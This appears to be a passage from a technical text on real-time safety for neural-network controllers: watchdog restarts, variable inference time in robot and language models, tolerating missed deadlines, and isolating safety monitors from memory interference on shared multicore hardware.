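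A *watchdog*, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless software resets it in time, detects such faults. Each critical task records its finishing time in memory that survives a restart. A small monitoring task runs once the critical task's longest fault-free response time has passed, and resets the watchdog only if the record is up to date. If the monitoring task has crashed too, nothing resets the watchdog and the computer restarts. The software then uses an external clock to work out which tasks it must run again.

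The response-time equation gains two terms for a critical task:

$$R_i = C_i + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j + C_r + \sum_{j \in hp(i) \cup \{i\}} C_j$$

Here $C_r$ is the time the restart takes, and the last sum is the work that the restart destroys. In the worst case, each task is interrupted just before it finishes by the task ranked next above it, and the computer restarts just before the highest-ranked task finishes, so all of them have to start again.

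A restart can greatly lengthen a task's response time even if restarting takes no time. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks that need 1, 2 and 4 units of time and have periods of 3, 8 and 22. The equation gives the third task a response time of 12 without a restart and 29 with one, which is past its deadline of 22.

Without preemption, a restart can destroy only one task's work, but urgent tasks must wait for long ones to finish. In the three-task example, this wait also caused a missed deadline. Making only the last unit of the third task's work uninterruptible solved the problem. In simulations with 500 task sets per data point, task sets passed more often with such partial limits on preemption than with full preemption or none. With full preemption, every set that used less than half of the processor passed.

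For the braking car, suppose the fallback controller is the highest-ranked task and takes 1 millisecond to run. It may have to run twice, so the restart must take at most $20 - 2 \times 1 = 18$ milliseconds. Abdi and colleagues report that many embedded computers with small real-time operating systems can restart very quickly after careful optimisation. A computer that has to boot Linux and load a neural network would take far longer than 18 milliseconds.

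The approach also makes stronger assumptions about faults. Faults may stop the fallback controller from producing output but must never change that output. They must also be rare enough that at most one restart occurs in the time the pattern of critical tasks takes to repeat, which is 100 milliseconds for tasks with periods of 20 and 50 milliseconds. If an input makes the network crash the operating system every time, the computer could restart repeatedly. A temporal enforcer in a hypervisor would keep working then, as the crash test on the Raspberry Pi showed.

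In return, restarting needs no verified hypervisor and can bring the learned controller back into service. Abdi and colleagues built a prototype for a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom, and the helicopter stayed within its safe states during faults in the control logic, applications and operating system. *Application and System-level Software Fault Tolerance Through Full System Restarts* (2017) describes a related design that instead uses a fallback controller chosen to keep the machine safe as long as the controller can send at least one command after each restart.

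## Handling a neural controller whose inference time varies

A timer keeps the machine safe when the network is late, but each takeover by the fallback controller interrupts the machine's task. How often this happens depends on how much the inference time varies and on what the system does with a late output.

### Networks with fixed and variable work

A simple feed-forward network, such as the pendulum's, performs the same operations for every input. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, does too if the image size is fixed.

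Other networks do more work for some inputs than for others:

| Kind of network | What depends on the input | What limits the work |
|---|---|---|
| Early-exit network | How many layers run before the network is confident enough to stop | The total number of layers |
| Object detector | How many candidate objects it has to compare | A maximum number of candidates |
| Sparse network | Which inputs or parts of the network it can skip | The work needed if it skips nothing |
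| Iterative sampler | How many refinement steps it takes to reach a given accuracy | A fixed number of steps |
| Token generator | The length of the answer | A token limit |

The inputs that take longest to process often come from dangerous situations. Many detectors remove duplicates by comparing candidates in pairs, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates and almost 500,000 for 1,000. A crowded crossing therefore takes longer than an empty road. An early-exit network stops early on easy images but runs all its layers on confusing ones.

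Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and return a *chunk*, a list of the robot's next several commands. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, timed 18 of these models on two computers suitable for use on a robot. Generating the commands usually took most of the time, roughly

$$T_{\text{action}} \approx N\,t$$

where $N$ is the number of iterations and $t$ the time for one. Models that use *flow matching* start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over a fixed number of steps. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, each step took 4 to 107 milliseconds. Models that write their commands as text needed 20 to 52 milliseconds for every token. The fastest model had a median of 77 milliseconds per call. The slowest, which writes 208 tokens, took 6.3 seconds. Model size explained at most 15% of the variation.

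Those medians come from different models. The inference time of a single model with a fixed number of steps can vary only modestly. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports 61.6 ± 6.2 milliseconds over 620 calls to a policy with ten flow-matching steps. Inference time varies much more in models that generate tokens. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a language model's fast answers had 7 tokens, while its answers with reasoning had a median of about 1,260 tokens on a busy server.

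*SnowballCost* (2026) measured a language-model service that received about one request per second. Ordinary answers took a median of 11.7 seconds, but nine of the 901 requests led to extremely long answers, which took a median of 8,541 seconds (more than two hours). These were just under 1% of requests, so even the 99th percentile could have looked normal. In both groups, the first token arrived after a median of 0.12 seconds, so a fast first token does not show that an answer will finish soon.

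### Delays from outside the network

The pendulum's network does the same work every time, but its slowest round trip took almost 14 times as long as its fastest. Most of that variation must therefore come from the software and hardware around the network. In *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2022) looked for causes of varying inference time in the input data, I/O, the model, the runtime software, the hardware and the complete perception system.

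Before a graphics processor (GPU) can run a network, the main processor must prepare the work and put it in a queue. If the main processor is busy with another task, the GPU sits idle. If the GPU is busy with another program, it may finish that program's work before starting the network.

Some software libraries compile the network on its first run, as on the spacecraft computer, or recompile it when an input has a new shape. A program that requests memory during inference may have to wait for the operating system to allocate it. Language-model servers store intermediate results for each token and may pause a running request when the memory for these results fills up.

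Heat can slow a network for minutes at a time. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, and at three-quarters of full speed the same computation takes a third longer.

Engineers can run the network once in advance, reserve all its memory before the machine starts, and fix the clock at a speed the cooling can sustain. Speeding up the network helps less than expected if the other steps stay slow. When Xu, Tan and colleagues optimised one model, the share of call time spent preparing the input on the main processor rose from 12% to 39%, partly because idle processor threads took time to wake up.

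Published latency figures often leave these delays out. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports the median of 50 runs after ten warm-up runs, without compilation, input preparation or communication. That figure is reasonable for comparing networks, but it does not measure a robot's reaction time. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, capturing and transferring the camera image took about 50 milliseconds, inference took 62, and the robot took another 15 to start moving. Inference therefore accounted for less than half of the total of about 127 milliseconds.

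### Code with a bounded execution time

Static analysis can bound the execution time of a network that does a fixed amount of work, if its code is simple enough. ACETONE turns a trained feed-forward network into plain C code with fixed loops and memory reserved in advance. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues used it on an image network based on GoogLeNet in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026). The analysis tool OTAWA bounded each layer separately, and the bounds added up to 29.0 billion cycles, which would take 29 seconds at a billion cycles per second.

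Spreading the layers over four processor cores reduced the bound by only 8%, to 26.8 billion cycles. Two early convolution layers account for 83% of the work, and the tool cannot split a layer between cores. For the part of the network that could run in parallel, the bound fell by 46%. The measured saving for this part on a four-core board was 31%. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues attribute the smaller saving to cores waiting for each other before overwriting shared data.

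Their bound does not apply to that board, because OTAWA has no model of the board's processor and they had to analyse a different one. They also add a margin for competition for memory instead of analysing it. On the board, one layer usually took around 500,000 cycles but was much slower in one of ten runs. The input layer also slowed down a lot when all four cores were active.

*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), by Pearce, Roop and colleagues, instead used Patmos, a processor designed to make timing analysis easier. Their network drives a one-tenth-scale racing car and must produce a command every 100 milliseconds. Static analysis guaranteed that it would finish within 82.83 milliseconds, provided it used fixed-point numbers, which are integers scaled by a constant. With floating-point numbers, the analysis was too inaccurate to guarantee the deadline.

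Fixed-point numbers round the network's outputs slightly differently. This may affect how well the car drives, but the safety argument holds for any command the network might send. The guarantee leaves about 17 milliseconds in each period for everything else on the same processor, including the monitor and the fallback controller.

An accelerator can be equally predictable if its compiler schedules what each unit does in every cycle and software controls what its fast memory contains. The execution time is then the length of that schedule. But the accelerator may still have to wait for input data or for weights from memory it shares with other programs. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues target ordinary processors because they think the aircraft industry is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

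### Limiting steps and tokens

An iterative network does a bounded amount of work if it always runs the same number of steps. Running fewer steps also makes it faster. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) estimates that cutting the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$ from its full number of steps to one would reduce its inference time only from 150 to 90 milliseconds, because processing the images and instruction takes more than half of a full call. For SmolVLA, a smaller policy, the time would fall from 206 to about 49 milliseconds, which leaves less than a millisecond to spare if the robot needs a command every 50 milliseconds.

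For a language model, engineers can limit the number of tokens it generates. They also have to limit the length of its input, because each new token takes slightly longer as the text grows. Fan, Zou and Ma (2026), in *TimeBill*, model the total time as

$$T = t_{\text{prefill}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\bigl(p\,(N_x + i - 1) + q\bigr)$$

where $N_x$ is the number of input tokens, $N$ the number of output tokens, and $t_{\text{prefill}}$ the time to read the input and produce the first token. The constants $p$ and $q$ come from measurements on the actual hardware. The fitted times were off by an average of less than 2%.

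TimeBill uses a smaller language model to predict $N$ before the main model answers. These predictions were off by 43 tokens on average. To be cautious, Fan and colleagues multiply each prediction by five and call the result an estimate of the WCET. If this estimate exceeds the time available, the system speeds up the main model by discarding some of its stored information about the input, which can make the answer worse.

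If the smaller model predicts 100 tokens, the estimate allows for 500, so a 600-token answer would exceed it. The estimate is therefore not a WCET bound. A fixed token limit would stop that answer, but a half-written command may be useless. Even with the limit, the time per token is still a measured value, and the formula leaves out delays such as the processor slowing down when it gets hot.

### Waiting for a shared language model

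A robot may use a language model on a server that processes other requests at the same time, and each request can slow down the others. In *Late but Valuable*, a heavier load added 48 seconds to answers that used reasoning. In a test that gradually increased the load, most of the extra time came from slower generation, not from waiting to start.

Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, calculates the longest response time for important requests on such a server. Suppose the server can process $C$ requests at once, admits at most $B$ important ones in each time window, and needs at most $s_{\max}$ for any request. When an important request arrives, less important ones may occupy every place. The server does not interrupt them, so the new request has to wait until one finishes. The important requests then run in groups of $C$, which gives

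$$T \le s_{\max}\left(1 + \left\lceil \frac{B}{C} \right\rceil\right)$$

With four places, four important requests and $s_{\max} = 660$ milliseconds, the limit is 1.32 seconds for answers of about 16 tokens. Answers of 256 tokens take about 4 seconds each on Tsai's hardware, which raises the limit to about 8 seconds.

The formula is only as reliable as $s_{\max}$. Tsai measured a longest request of 601 milliseconds and does not claim that 660 milliseconds is a proved WCET bound. A typical request slowed from 386 to 460 milliseconds under heavy load, so engineers cannot measure $s_{\max}$ on an idle server. The formula also assumes that important requests do not build up from one window to the next.

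Marref, Tarmissi and Chaibi (2026) apply response-time theory more fully, to both the wait for the first token and the gaps between tokens. According to Tsai, their test uses the longest possible answer length instead of a predicted one and admits a request only if it can meet its deadlines. In simulations of a single GPU, no admitted request missed its deadline, even at ten times the normal load. The result depends on correct limits on the time each iteration takes, and it does not cover several connected servers.

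The test can also reject many requests. When Tsai adapted it to a server with several places, the safe setting admitted nothing with a deadline of 1.2 seconds or less. But an overloaded server must reject some requests. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that no scheduling method can keep delays bounded if the expected work needs more memory for intermediate results than the server has. If the server rejects a robot's request, the robot receives no new command, so its designers still have to decide what happens without one.

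### What a late output does

If the monitor waits for the network, the whole inference time becomes part of the reaction time. In the braking example, the sensor and the brakes already take 35 milliseconds. With another 150 milliseconds for inference, the car needs 23 metres to stop safely from 15 m/s, even if the monitor and fallback controller take no time. With an inference time of 6.3 seconds, the car could accelerate for so long that it would need about 250 metres, and if the network might never finish, no distance is enough.

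A timer removes the inference time from this calculation, but the fallback controller then takes over whenever the network is late, even if the network's command would have been safe. Suppose a network produces 20 commands per second and 1% of them are late, at random. The timer then expires about once every 5 seconds while the network is in control. If the fallback controller keeps control for 1.5 seconds each time, it drives the machine 23% of the time.

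The system must also either stop the unfinished run (a *kill* policy) or let it finish and skip the runs that would have started in the meantime (a *skip-next* policy). Killing a run may not free the hardware at once, since a GPU often has to finish the piece of work it has started.

The third option is to reuse an earlier output. Repeating the last command is simple, but if that command was to accelerate, the car keeps accelerating. A chunk usually works better because it contains a separate command for each time step. But all of its commands come from the same observation, so in a chunk of 50 sent at 20 per second, the last one relies on a camera image that is 2.45 seconds old.

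The monitor can check each stored command against the latest sensor reading just before the machine carries it out. This check does not wait for the network, so variation in inference time does not affect the monitor's response time. Alternatively, the monitor can check the whole chunk of commands in advance, as in black-box Simplex. The chunk must then end in a permanently safe state, which an ordinary robot policy does not ensure. A robot arm can often stop and hold its position when the commands run out, but a car on a motorway or a balancing pole cannot.

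### Robot policies beside a fast local loop

Many robots now run their policy *asynchronously*, carrying out one chunk of commands while the network computes the next. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes a version in which the robot keeps a queue of commands and sends its observations to a separate policy server. The local program only fetches the next command, so it can run at a steady rate even if the server's response time varies.

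The robot must request a new chunk before the old one runs out. If inference takes up to $d$ control periods, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) starts inference at least $d$ periods before the switch to the new chunk, so a command is always available. This works only if $d$ is an upper limit. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calculates $d$ by rounding down, whereas *Same Path, Less Time* rounds up. For an inference time of 206 milliseconds and a control period of 50 milliseconds, rounding down gives four periods, so a robot that requested the chunk four periods ahead would have no command for 6 milliseconds.

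Delay also makes a chunk out of date, because the network plans the commands from the robot's observed position and the robot has moved by the time they arrive. *VLASH* (2025) corrects for this by adding the commands still in the queue to the robot's current position to predict where it will be, then having the network plan from there. This predicts the robot's own movement but not that of a person who walks into its path.

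Real-time chunking, the method in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, guides the network towards a new chunk that continues smoothly from the old one. According to *Same Path, Less Time*, the extra calculations make $\pi_{0.5}$ inference 1.79 times longer, which increases the delay from three periods to six. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a variant that simulates delays during training instead and does not lengthen inference.

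A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, which *FASTER* (2026) says asynchronous methods often overlook. Suppose inference takes 150 milliseconds and each run starts as soon as the last one ends. If a hazard appears just after the camera takes a picture, the next picture comes 150 milliseconds later, and the first command that accounts for the hazard comes 150 milliseconds after that. The delay is therefore up to 300 milliseconds, plus camera and motor delays. If the robot uses 25 commands before requesting the next chunk, the delay can reach 1.4 seconds.

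The usual test of whether a policy is fast enough has the same weakness. Xu, Tan and colleagues divide the time per call by the number of commands in the chunk and compare the result with the 50-millisecond control period. Ten of the 19 configurations they tested passed on the Jetson. A policy that returns 50 commands could take almost 2.5 seconds per call and still pass, because its queue would not run empty. This test shows whether the robot can keep moving, but a monitor also has to catch hazards that appear after the policy's last observation.

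For this reason, the monitor and the fallback controller belong in the fast local loop, where they use new sensor readings and do not wait for the policy. Engineers can also keep slow outputs out of the policy's own control loop. In *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a drone's model takes 51 milliseconds to produce one action token and 165 milliseconds to add three sentences about what it sees, so the drone generates descriptions less often, as a background service. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) divides the work similarly to schedule computing tasks from vehicles. A language model occasionally adjusts the scheduling policy, while a simple algorithm assigns each task without waiting for the model.

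### Tolerating missed deadlines

Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that engineers should not treat every missed deadline as a failure. A tight bound on worst-case execution time (WCET) is hard to find on modern hardware, and because the longest runs are extremely rare, designing for them can waste most of the processor's time. They also point out that a missed deadline may do little harm when a machine is steady but a lot during a critical manoeuvre. They propose calculating how far missed deadlines can push the machine from its ideal path.

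The calculation needs a rule for which patterns of missed deadlines can occur. A *weakly-hard constraint* requires at least $m$ of any $k$ consecutive runs to finish on time. Another rule allows at most $m$ misses in a row. A small state machine can represent either rule by tracking recent misses. Engineers then look for the largest deviation that any permitted pattern can cause within a limited time. If that deviation stays within the safe limit, the controlled machine tolerates those misses.

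The result depends on what the machine does when a command is missing. Under a *hold* policy it repeats the last command, and under a *zero* policy it sets the command to zero. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 15 m/s, its last command was to accelerate at 3 m/s², and it needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. Its safety margin, the gap minus the stopping distance, shrinks as follows:

| Missed commands in a row | Margin lost with hold | Margin lost with zero |
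|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 m | 0.75 m |
| 3 | 3.43 m | 2.25 m |
| 10 | 11.8 m | 7.5 m |

The argument is convincing for the learned controller. A network with a long tail of inference times would need an enormous reserve to meet every deadline, and a late command usually only makes the machine perform worse. The table shows how much margin the car loses with each missed deadline, which helps engineers choose between a faster network and a more accurate one. If the monitor checks the margin independently and calls the fallback controller in time, safety does not depend on how many deadlines the network misses.

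Without such a monitor, engineers would have to prove the limit on consecutive misses, and an average miss rate is not enough to prove it. If 1% of commands are late and the delays are independent, a network that runs 20 times per second would miss three deadlines in a row about once every 14 hours. But delays often have a common cause. If the processor overheats, every command could be late until the processor cools down.

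The argument is much weaker for the fallback controller. A takeover is always a critical manoeuvre, so the cases where a missed deadline does little harm are mostly irrelevant. If the fallback controller has 55 milliseconds to take over and acts 20 milliseconds late, the car can hit the obstacle at about 2.3 m/s. Long runs are rare in normal operation, but they may be more common during a takeover because the takeover code may not be in the cache.

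A pessimistic bound also wastes less time when the program is small. The bound for the constraint monitor analysed earlier was about 4 microseconds. Even a bound 100 times higher would use only 0.4 milliseconds of the 20 milliseconds available to the monitor and the fallback controller.

Once the fallback controller has taken over, some machines can tolerate further missed deadlines. If the car is already braking fully, a hold policy keeps the brakes on, while a zero policy would release them. The pendulum needs frequent corrections, so engineers would have to calculate how many it can miss. They could also start the takeover one period earlier to allow for a missed run, but they would still need a WCET bound to prove that the next run finishes on time.

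## Keeping the neural controller from slowing the monitor down

A monitor that never waits for the network can still run late because of it. A chip's cores usually share cache, memory and cooling, so a network running on one core or on the GPU can delay a monitor on another core. The monitor then takes longer to execute the same instructions on the same data, so a WCET bound calculated for an otherwise idle chip no longer holds.

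### One memory access through a shared chip

Suppose the monitor needs a row of its constraint table. The request may have to pass through five stages:

| Stage | What normally happens | How inference can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Private cache | The core finds the data within a few cycles | On some chips, data evicted from the shared cache also disappears from the private ones |
| Shared cache | The cache returns the data or passes the request on | The network's data replaces the monitor's, or fills the cache's internal buffers |
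| Interconnect | The request travels to the memory controller | Other requests go first |
| Memory controller | The controller chooses which request to serve next | A long queue builds up, and later requests may overtake |
| Memory bank | The bank opens a row and reads the data | The bank has to open other rows first |

The internal buffers of the shared cache cause the least obvious delays. A cache keeps a list of the misses it is waiting for and a buffer of changed data it still has to write back to memory. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2019) explains that the whole cache blocks when either is full. It then accepts no requests from any core, even for data it already holds, so a read that normally takes a few cycles may take hundreds.

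Main memory consists of banks that work in parallel, but each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* that two requests for different rows of the same bank must be 45 to 65 nanoseconds apart, and that this gap has hardly changed over several generations of memory. At 60 nanoseconds and 64 bytes per request, one bank delivers about 1.07 GB per second. The Jetson Orin AGX, an Nvidia board often used in robots, has a peak bandwidth of 204.8 GB per second, but its processors share only about half a percent of that if all requests go to different rows of one bank.

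The neural controller can also delay the monitor through shared resources other than memory. If the monitor calls an operating-system function that needs a lock held by a graphics driver, it has to wait for the driver to release the lock. A sensor on the same USB controller as the network's camera may deliver its readings late. If inference heats the chip enough to lower its clock speed, the monitor takes longer to run the same number of cycles.

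Engineers cannot always fix the clock speed either. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports that the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer whose processor and GPU share one memory, accepts a limit on the processor's clock speed but does not apply it.

### How a single-core bound fails

The constraint monitor analysed earlier needs 570 cycles for its own instructions and can miss its private cache three times. Suppose it now runs at 1 GHz, so that one cycle takes one nanosecond, and each miss takes 60 cycles when nothing else uses the memory. Its bound is

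$$570 + 3 \times 60 = 750 \text{ cycles}$$

Suppose the other cores and the GPU can have 64 requests waiting for the same memory bank, and the memory controller serves requests in order of arrival. Each miss can then take $65 \times 60 = 3{,}900$ cycles. If the monitor's code is in a shared cache instead of a private one, other programs can also evict it between any two uses, so all 24 accesses can miss.

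| Situation | Possible misses | Cycles per miss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cache, idle memory | 3 | 60 | 750 cycles |
| Private cache, busy memory | 3 | 3,900 | 12,270 cycles |
| Shared cache, busy memory | 24 | 3,900 | 94,170 cycles |

The last bound is about 126 times the first, but at 94 microseconds it is less than 0.5% of the braking car's 20-millisecond computing budget. A larger monitor could exceed that budget. A safety filter that misses the cache 10,000 times waits a total of 0.6 milliseconds if the memory is idle and up to 39 milliseconds if it is busy.

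Real memory controllers can delay the monitor's request longer than in this example. Most give priority to requests for rows that are already open, and they collect writes and send them in large batches. Both practices improve average speed but can make the monitor's request wait behind later ones. A valid bound therefore requires a limit on how many later requests can go first, as well as on the length of the queue.

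### Measured slowdowns

The studies below compared how long a program took to run alone with how long it took alongside a competing workload. On the Raspberry Pi and Odroid boards, the competing programs ran on the other processor cores and were designed to cause as much delay as possible. On the last two machines, the competing workload was an ordinary language model generating text on the GPU.

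| Platform | Program that slowed down | Competing workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Reads from the shared cache | Three programs writing to memory | Up to 346× |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Image-processing benchmarks | Same | Up to 81× |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Small embedded benchmarks | Same | Up to 5.4× |
| Odroid C2 | Image-processing benchmarks | Same | Up to 32× |
| Odroid XU4 | Image-processing benchmarks | Same | Up to 8× |
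| Raspberry Pi 5 | Sequential reads from memory | Three programs writing to one memory bank | 88× |
| DGX Spark | Four robot and memory-search tasks | Language model on the GPU | 1.7–2.5× |
| Server with an H200 GPU | Same | Same | None |

The H200 has its own memory, separate from the processor's, which explains why the same tasks did not slow down there.

On the Raspberry Pi 3, the small benchmarks slowed down much less than the image-processing ones because most of their data fits in the private cache. A monitor that evaluates a short formula should benefit in the same way. The Pi 3 slowed down far more than the Odroid XU4, which has more complex out-of-order cores. This is surprising because the Pi 3's simple cores execute instructions in order, which usually makes them easier to analyse. In a simulator, Bechtel and Yun traced such delays to the cache's write buffer, which fills up faster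 when the processor fetches data in advance. They think this may also have caused the slowdowns on the real boards.

Total memory traffic is a poor predictor of slowdown. The programs that slowed the Raspberry Pi 5 by a factor of 88 wrote less than 440 MB per second, under 3% of the board's peak bandwidth. Programs that read from all the banks used far more bandwidth and did less harm. Sullivan and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which a program sends one request to each of eight banks at once. If a competitor also spreads eight requests over the banks, each of the program's requests waits for one competing request. If the competitor sends all eight to the same bank, one of the program's requests may wait for all of them, and the program cannot continue until that request is complete.

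The DGX Spark results are more representative of a neural controller, but 2.5 is not a safe factor for every monitor because it is the maximum observed for particular tasks and one kind of inference. A different network or software library may access memory differently. If the learned controller's software is treated as untrusted in the safety argument, the argument also has to cover a fault or an attack that makes this software behave like the programs on the Raspberry Pi.

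However, a small monitor may slow down less than these tasks did. Three of them move between 250 MB and 1.1 GB of data per run. A drone controller that solves quadratic programs, much like a safety filter, moves at most 2 MB.

### Analysing the cores together

Engineers can try to include interference in the WCET bound instead of measuring it. *A Unified WCET Analysis Framework for Multi-core Platforms*, by Chattopadhyay, Kee and colleagues, does this for cores that have private first-level caches but share a second-level cache and a bus.

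Their analysis first classifies each access as if the program ran alone. It then identifies which lines the other core's program could evict from the shared cache and treats the affected hits as uncertain. It represents the time of each pipeline stage as an interval that covers both a hit and a miss, so the bound stays valid despite timing anomalies.

The bus gives each core a fixed time slot in turn. Let $S$ be the length of a slot, $C$ the number of cores, $o$ the time since the current round began, and $t$ the time the access needs. For the core with the first slot, the access takes

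$$\Delta(o, t) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } o + t \le S \\ t + CS - o & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With two cores and 50-cycle slots, an access that misses both caches needs 37 cycles. If it starts 13 cycles into the round, it finishes just as the slot ends. If it starts one cycle later, it no longer fits and waits for the next round, so it takes $37 + 100 - 14 = 123$ cycles. This delay is long, but it does not depend on what the other core does, so a neural network running there could not increase it.

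In tests with two cores, the bounds were on average about 50% above the longest simulated runs. Part of this gap may be because the simulations missed the worst case, since it is hard to make two programs interfere with each other as much as possible. Most analyses took seconds, and the longest took about five minutes.

The method is difficult to apply to a chip that runs a neural controller. It needs the exact cache policy, the bus timing and the code of every program that shares the cache. A robot's chip may have an undocumented memory controller and a GPU, and its inference software includes large libraries and drivers. The published version assumes least-recently-used replacement and separate buses for instructions and data. In the tests, every data access hit the first-level cache, and bounds were looser for some programs when the other core ran code with many possible paths.

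Giving each core its own part of the shared cache often produced tighter bounds. The analysis then doesn't have to work out which cache lines the other program can evict.

### Giving the monitor separate hardware

Isolation limits what the network can do to the monitor, so engineers don't have to predict the network's memory accesses. The available methods leave different gaps:

| Method | Main cost | What can still delay the monitor |
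|---|---|---|
| Separate microcontroller or FPGA | Extra hardware, wiring and power | Data that arrives late from the main computer |
| Hypervisor with fixed partitions | Neither side can borrow the other's cores or devices | Shared caches and memory, unless it limits these too |
| Cache partitioning or locking | Less cache for other programs | Full cache buffers and memory queues |
| Memory-bandwidth limits | Slower inference | Bursts within the limit, and traffic the limiter does not count |
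| Pausing inference | Slower inference | GPU work that is already running |

A microcontroller with its own memory gives the strongest separation. It can read the sensors, run the monitor and the fallback controller, and drive the actuators without sharing resources with the network, so a single-core WCET bound is valid again. A small core on the same chip as the network gives this protection only if it keeps its code and data in its own memory and has its own path to the sensors and actuators.

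An FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, can also do part of the work in dedicated hardware. On the pendulum, FPGA circuits read the position sensors 16,000 times a second. Another circuit could compute $x^T P x$ in a fixed number of cycles.

Nesti and colleagues object that separate computers duplicate hardware, which is a problem for machines with strict limits on size, weight and power. The objection is weaker for a monitor that needs only a few multiplications than for one that has to process a laser scan.

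### Two domains on one chip

Nesti and colleagues therefore keep the learned and safe controllers on one chip, in separate virtual machines. Their hypervisor, CLARE, applies the cache and bandwidth controls mentioned earlier and also gives each virtual machine its own processors, memory areas and devices.

On the pendulum, the side of the system that runs the learned controller cannot access the sensors or the motor directly. It receives the state through one message port and returns its command through another. Each port holds only the latest message, so old commands cannot accumulate.

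The second machine is a small rover that drives along a corridor. The safe side controls the laser scanner and the motor connection, and the learned side controls the camera and the internet connection. The scanner produces up to 300,000 points every 100 milliseconds, which the safe side reduces to three distances. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons computes a speed and a turning rate from these distances. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it.

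| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Safe side | One core, small real-time system | Two cores, reduced version of Linux |
| Learned side | Three cores, Linux | Two cores, Linux |
| Longest measured exchange with the network | 3.98 ms in 10,000 samples | Below 100 ms in 3,000 samples |

The virtual machines add little delay on the rover. In 10,000 tests, more than 99% of 64-byte messages made the round trip within 10 microseconds. The rover's exchange time also includes the network's inference, because the safe program waits for the network's output. A timer limits this wait so that the safe program can meet its deadline.

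When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond period. At its top speed of 3 m/s, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time. In another test, the team doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The speed limits took effect several times, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision or an emergency stop.

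These tests support the division of responsibilities, but they provide little evidence about memory interference. The rover's network has about 10,700 parameters, or roughly 43 KB of data, and the pendulum's is smaller. Both run on ordinary processor cores. By comparison, the language model on the DGX Spark reads about 15 GB from memory for every token. Nesti and colleagues leave the study of larger networks running on accelerators, and the timing analysis those networks would need, to future work.

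The pendulum's chip has the same type of core as the Raspberry Pi 3, the Cortex-A53. The two chips differ in other ways, but the Pi 3 results are a good reason to turn on the cache and bandwidth controls and test them under heavy load, since dividing the cores and memory areas may not be enough.

The design also took considerable work. On the rover, the team had to try several ways of dividing cores and devices, and the robotics software sometimes behaved unexpectedly when exchanging data between the two sides.

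### Dividing or locking the cache

Cache partitioning reserves part of the shared cache for the monitor, so the network cannot evict the monitor's data. On the Raspberry Pi 3, it reduced the test program's miss rate from 20.25% to 0.32% but barely changed the slowdown. Seven of the eight real benchmarks became even slower. The programs no longer competed for space, but they still shared the buffers that block the cache when full. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Bechtel and Yun, 2020), a follow-up study of two boards with out-of-order cores, warns that a malicious program may still delay critical tasks even when the system gives them separate cores and memory.

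*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) reports a similar problem on the Jetson Orin. Two of the tested ways of dividing the cache slowed one image-processing program more than leaving the cache undivided did.

The Orin's cores are grouped into clusters, each with its own third-level cache. When the competing program ran in a different cluster and its data fitted in that cluster's cache, the slowdown was too small to measure. The slowdown was still minimal when the competing data spilled into the cache that all clusters share. Engineers using this board should therefore keep the monitor and the network's processor threads in different clusters. The experiment did not include the GPU, which needs a separate test.

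Locking the constraint monitor's three lines in a private cache, which gave the 570-cycle bound earlier, also keeps its instruction fetches out of the shared memory's queues. Only the sensor readings and the final command still cross shared hardware. This works well for a short monitor, but a large optimisation routine may not fit in the cache.

### Limiting memory traffic

MemGuard, an extension to Linux, counts each core's cache misses and stops a core that has used up its memory allowance. It renews the allowance at regular intervals, typically every millisecond. Bechtel and Yun added a separate limit for writes, because writes caused the worst delays and most programs depend more on reads. On the Raspberry Pi 3, a write limit of 100 MB per second reduced the largest slowdown from about 345 times to 1.34 times, and a limit of 50 MB per second reduced it to 1.2 times.

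A limit on total traffic has to be very low to protect against programs that target a single bank. On a simulated four-core chip, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit three competing cores to 53 MB per second to keep the slowdown to about 10%. At that rate, the DGX Spark's language model would need almost five minutes to read the data for one token.

They therefore designed a limiter that counts the traffic to each bank separately. It allows 53 MB per second for each bank, so a program that spreads its accesses over eight banks can use almost eight times as much. Ordinary programs ran 5.74 times faster on average than under the total limit, while the protected program still slowed down by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.13. The limiter's circuit adds less than 0.5% to the chip's area and reduces the maximum clock speed by 3%, but engineers cannot add it to a chip they have already bought.

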